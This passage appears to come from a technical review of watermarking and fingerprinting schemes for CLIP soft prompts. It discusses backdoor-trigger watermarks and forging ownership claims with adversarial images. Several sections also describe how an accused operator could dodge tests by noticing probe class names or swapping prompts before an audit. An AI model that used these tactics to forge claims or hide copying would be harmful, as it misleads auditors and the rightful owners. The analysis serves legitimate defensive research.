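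Registration doesn't prevent a false ownership claim based on adversarial images, because the accuser did register first. The proof of non-trivial ownership by Adi and colleagues doesn't rule out such a claim either, because it assumes that an accurate model makes no more errors on the accuser's chosen images than on ordinary ones, which is false for adversarial images.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 watermarking and fingerprinting schemes and attacked five of them by making false claims of ownership. They report that the false claims succeeded against all five schemes in realistic configurations, including claims on the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. The accuser in these attacks knew nothing about the accused model but had data similar to its training data.

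The outcome can depend on how the judge sets the match rate needed for a valid claim. Liu's team describe three options, which the SWAP results can illustrate:

- The highest rate among independent models, here 8.4%. This catches most copies but makes false claims easy.
- The lowest rate among copies, here 86.0% if we count the ones with added noise. This makes false claims hard, but a thief only has to weaken the mark a little more to escape.
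- An average over both groups, which would lie somewhere between these values. Liu's team consider this the most sensible choice in practice.

False ownership claims should be easier to make against prompts learned for CLIP than against separately trained networks, because the accuser already has the accused model's encoder. CoOp changes only the text vectors, so an altered image has the same vector in the accused model as in public CLIP.

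To test this, Yang and colleagues altered images so that public CLIP misclassified them, changing each colour value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. Models with independently trained CoOp and CoCoOp prompts also misclassified the images at high rates. The team reports that most images got the same wrong class from the source model and the independent one, and concludes that a malicious developer could fake a BWAP mark.

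The experiment supports the slightly narrower conclusion that these images would pass a test that checks only whether two models make the same mistakes. A judge who required the registered trigger and a single target class, as in a real BWAP mark, would reject them because each image had its own noise and could end up in any wrong class. An accuser could aim all the images at one class. Liu's team note that such targeted images transfer less well, but they also describe a way to improve this.

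A judge could also run the accuser's images on public CLIP with hand-written prompts. A real watermark in a prompt shouldn't work there, because the marked prompt is missing. Images made to fool public CLIP would still work, which would expose the false claim. An accuser who expected this check would need images that fool tuned prompts but not plain CLIP, and those are probably harder to make. Yang's team don't report such a test.

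### False claims against SWAP

Yang's team tried the same kind of attack on SWAP, but aimed for the secret order instead of a wrong class. Across four datasets and three kinds of independent prompt, the order appeared on 4.4% to 16.4% of the altered images. The team presents these rates as strong resistance to false claims.

However, the order appeared on only 4.2% to 13.1% of images in public CLIP, the model on which the team had made the changes. The attack therefore failed even without having to transfer to another model. This is surprising, because the mark requires differences of only a few thousandths between cosines, and changes of the same size were enough to make CLIP misclassify images. The team suggest that the order is too subtle for this kind of attack to produce. Alternatively, the attack may have gone in the wrong direction. The update rule given for the BWAP attack increases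 its loss, but producing the order requires decreasing the order loss, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the rule.

The adaptive version worked better on its source models. On Caltech101, the team attacked two kinds of prompt together and tested the images on a third. The order appeared on 89% to 98% of images with the two source prompts but on only 4.6% to 7.2% with the third, which is close to chance.

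This result is also hard to interpret, because the objective as written trains the two source prompts as well as the images. Training may have put a SWAP mark into those prompts. If so, they would show the order on any image, and there would be no reason to expect the altered images to work on a third prompt. A clearer test would keep several ordinary prompts fixed and change only the images.

An accuser might not need to alter any images. They could search public CLIP for class names whose scores naturally fall in the same order for almost every picture. If the gaps between the scores were large enough, the order would probably also hold with many independently trained prompts. The accuser could then register those names and that order as a SWAP mark. Yang's team don't report testing this.

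The registrar could prevent this by drawing the order at random after the developer submits the names and before training begins. The 1/n! bound would then apply to dishonest developers too. But with four classes, a developer could keep registering the same names until the natural order came up, which would take 24 attempts on average. The judge would therefore need to know how many marks each claimant had registered, or require more classes.

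### Digital signatures

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, instead prevent forgery with a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce. Their trigger is a message hidden in the image together with this signature. If the signature is valid, a program separate from the network changes the network's answer. A third-party auditor runs the test on signed images from the owner. Passing it without the key would require forging a signature, which is computationally infeasible.

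The watermark is in the checking program, so fine-tuning the network doesn't affect it. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't protect against distillation, in which a thief trains a new model on the original's answers. It would also give a soft prompt little protection, because a thief can copy the prompt's vectors without the program.

### Why fingerprints confuse independent prompts

Yang and colleagues tested three fingerprinting methods on two prompts for Caltech101, one trained with MaPLe and the other with PromptSRC. The two prompts shared no training images, though all the images came from the same dataset. They treated each prompt in turn as the original and the other as the suspect.

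| Method | What it compares | Result for the two independent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Inference | Distances of the owner's training images and other images from the class boundaries | p-values of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ |
| UAP | Responses to noise patterns that cause errors on many images | 100% on its similarity measure |
| ADV-TRA | Predictions along a path of small image changes that crosses class boundaries | 100% detection rate |

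All three methods wrongly identified one prompt as a copy of the other. Yang's team attribute this to the prompts learning from similar data and to most of CLIP's features staying the same during prompt training. The second reason is especially important for small modules because the frozen encoders determine most of both models' behavior. A fingerprint of the whole classifier may therefore mainly identify CLIP.

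The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Testing public CLIP with a hand-written prompt would help. If that combination also counted as a copy, the fingerprint could hardly be specific to either prompt. The results also come from only one pair of prompts on one dataset, so they show that these methods can fail but not how often.

Fingerprints are also vulnerable to false ownership claims. *FIT-Print* (2025) attacked three fingerprinting methods that compare how models respond to test samples. After the attack, independent models were about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer.

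If the shared encoder is watermarked, every prompt, adapter and linear probe built on it may show the mark, whoever trained it. The encoder's owner can use the mark to show that a service uses the encoder. The owner of a prompt can't use it to show that the service copied the prompt, unless nobody else had access to that encoder. A mark in the prompt itself can distinguish it from other prompts, but it gives the prompt's owner no claim to the encoder.

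Retraining also raises the question Adi and colleagues ask, "when is it still my model?" They answer that, in practice, the owner can still claim a model that performs well on both the original task and the trigger images. They leave a theoretical definition to future work. If someone adapts a copied prompt to a new task, the prompt may keep the mark but fail the original task, so their practical rule wouldn't settle the dispute.

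### What access the test requires

The table compares the access that the schemes need and who would normally have it.

| Access | What the owner can test | Who would normally have it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Backdoors aimed at one of the service's own classes, and encoder marks that only need labels | Any customer |
| Scores | The same marks, often with fewer images | Customers of services that return scores |
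| The right to add class names | SWAP, and BWAP with its made-up target class | Customers of services that accept any class name |
| Vectors | SSLGuard, VLPMarker and BadCLIP++ as a watermark | Customers of services that sell vectors |
| Internal modules | GuardVLA | An examiner working with the operator |
| Files | SEAL, and direct comparison of modules | An examiner, or anyone if the module is public |

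The main obstacle for SWAP is probably that the owner must be able to add class names. If a pet classifier has a fixed list of breeds, the owner can't test for "Target 1", even if the classifier returns a score for every breed. BWAP has the same problem with its made-up class, so an owner who expects a fixed list would have to choose a real breed as the target.

If a service accepts any class names, the owner might not need it to return scores. The owner could submit only the four made-up classes, note which one ranks first, then remove it and repeat. Three queries per image would reveal the whole order, because adding or removing classes doesn't change how CLIP ranks the others.

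These queries also reveal the secret to the service. Liu's team point out that an accuser can test a service through its ordinary interface without the company knowing. But an operator who logged requests might notice a customer asking about "Target 1" to "Target 4", and could reject those names or shuffle their scores without affecting other customers. Names of real objects would make the test less conspicuous.

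Once the company is openly accused, it has little reason to cooperate if it did copy the module. It can replace the prompt before an official test or stop accepting new class names. So before accusing the company, the owner would do better to have an independent party test the service as an ordinary customer. Sun and colleagues assume that the accused provider will cooperate with a GuardVLA test, though the provider doesn't have to reveal its training data or all of its parameters.

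An examiner who has both prompt files may not need a watermark. Two independently trained CoOp prompts wouldn't contain the same numbers, so an exact match would be very strong evidence of copying. A watermark is more useful when the thief has altered the prompt or keeps the file private, but if the file is private, the owner has to rely on whatever access the service allows.
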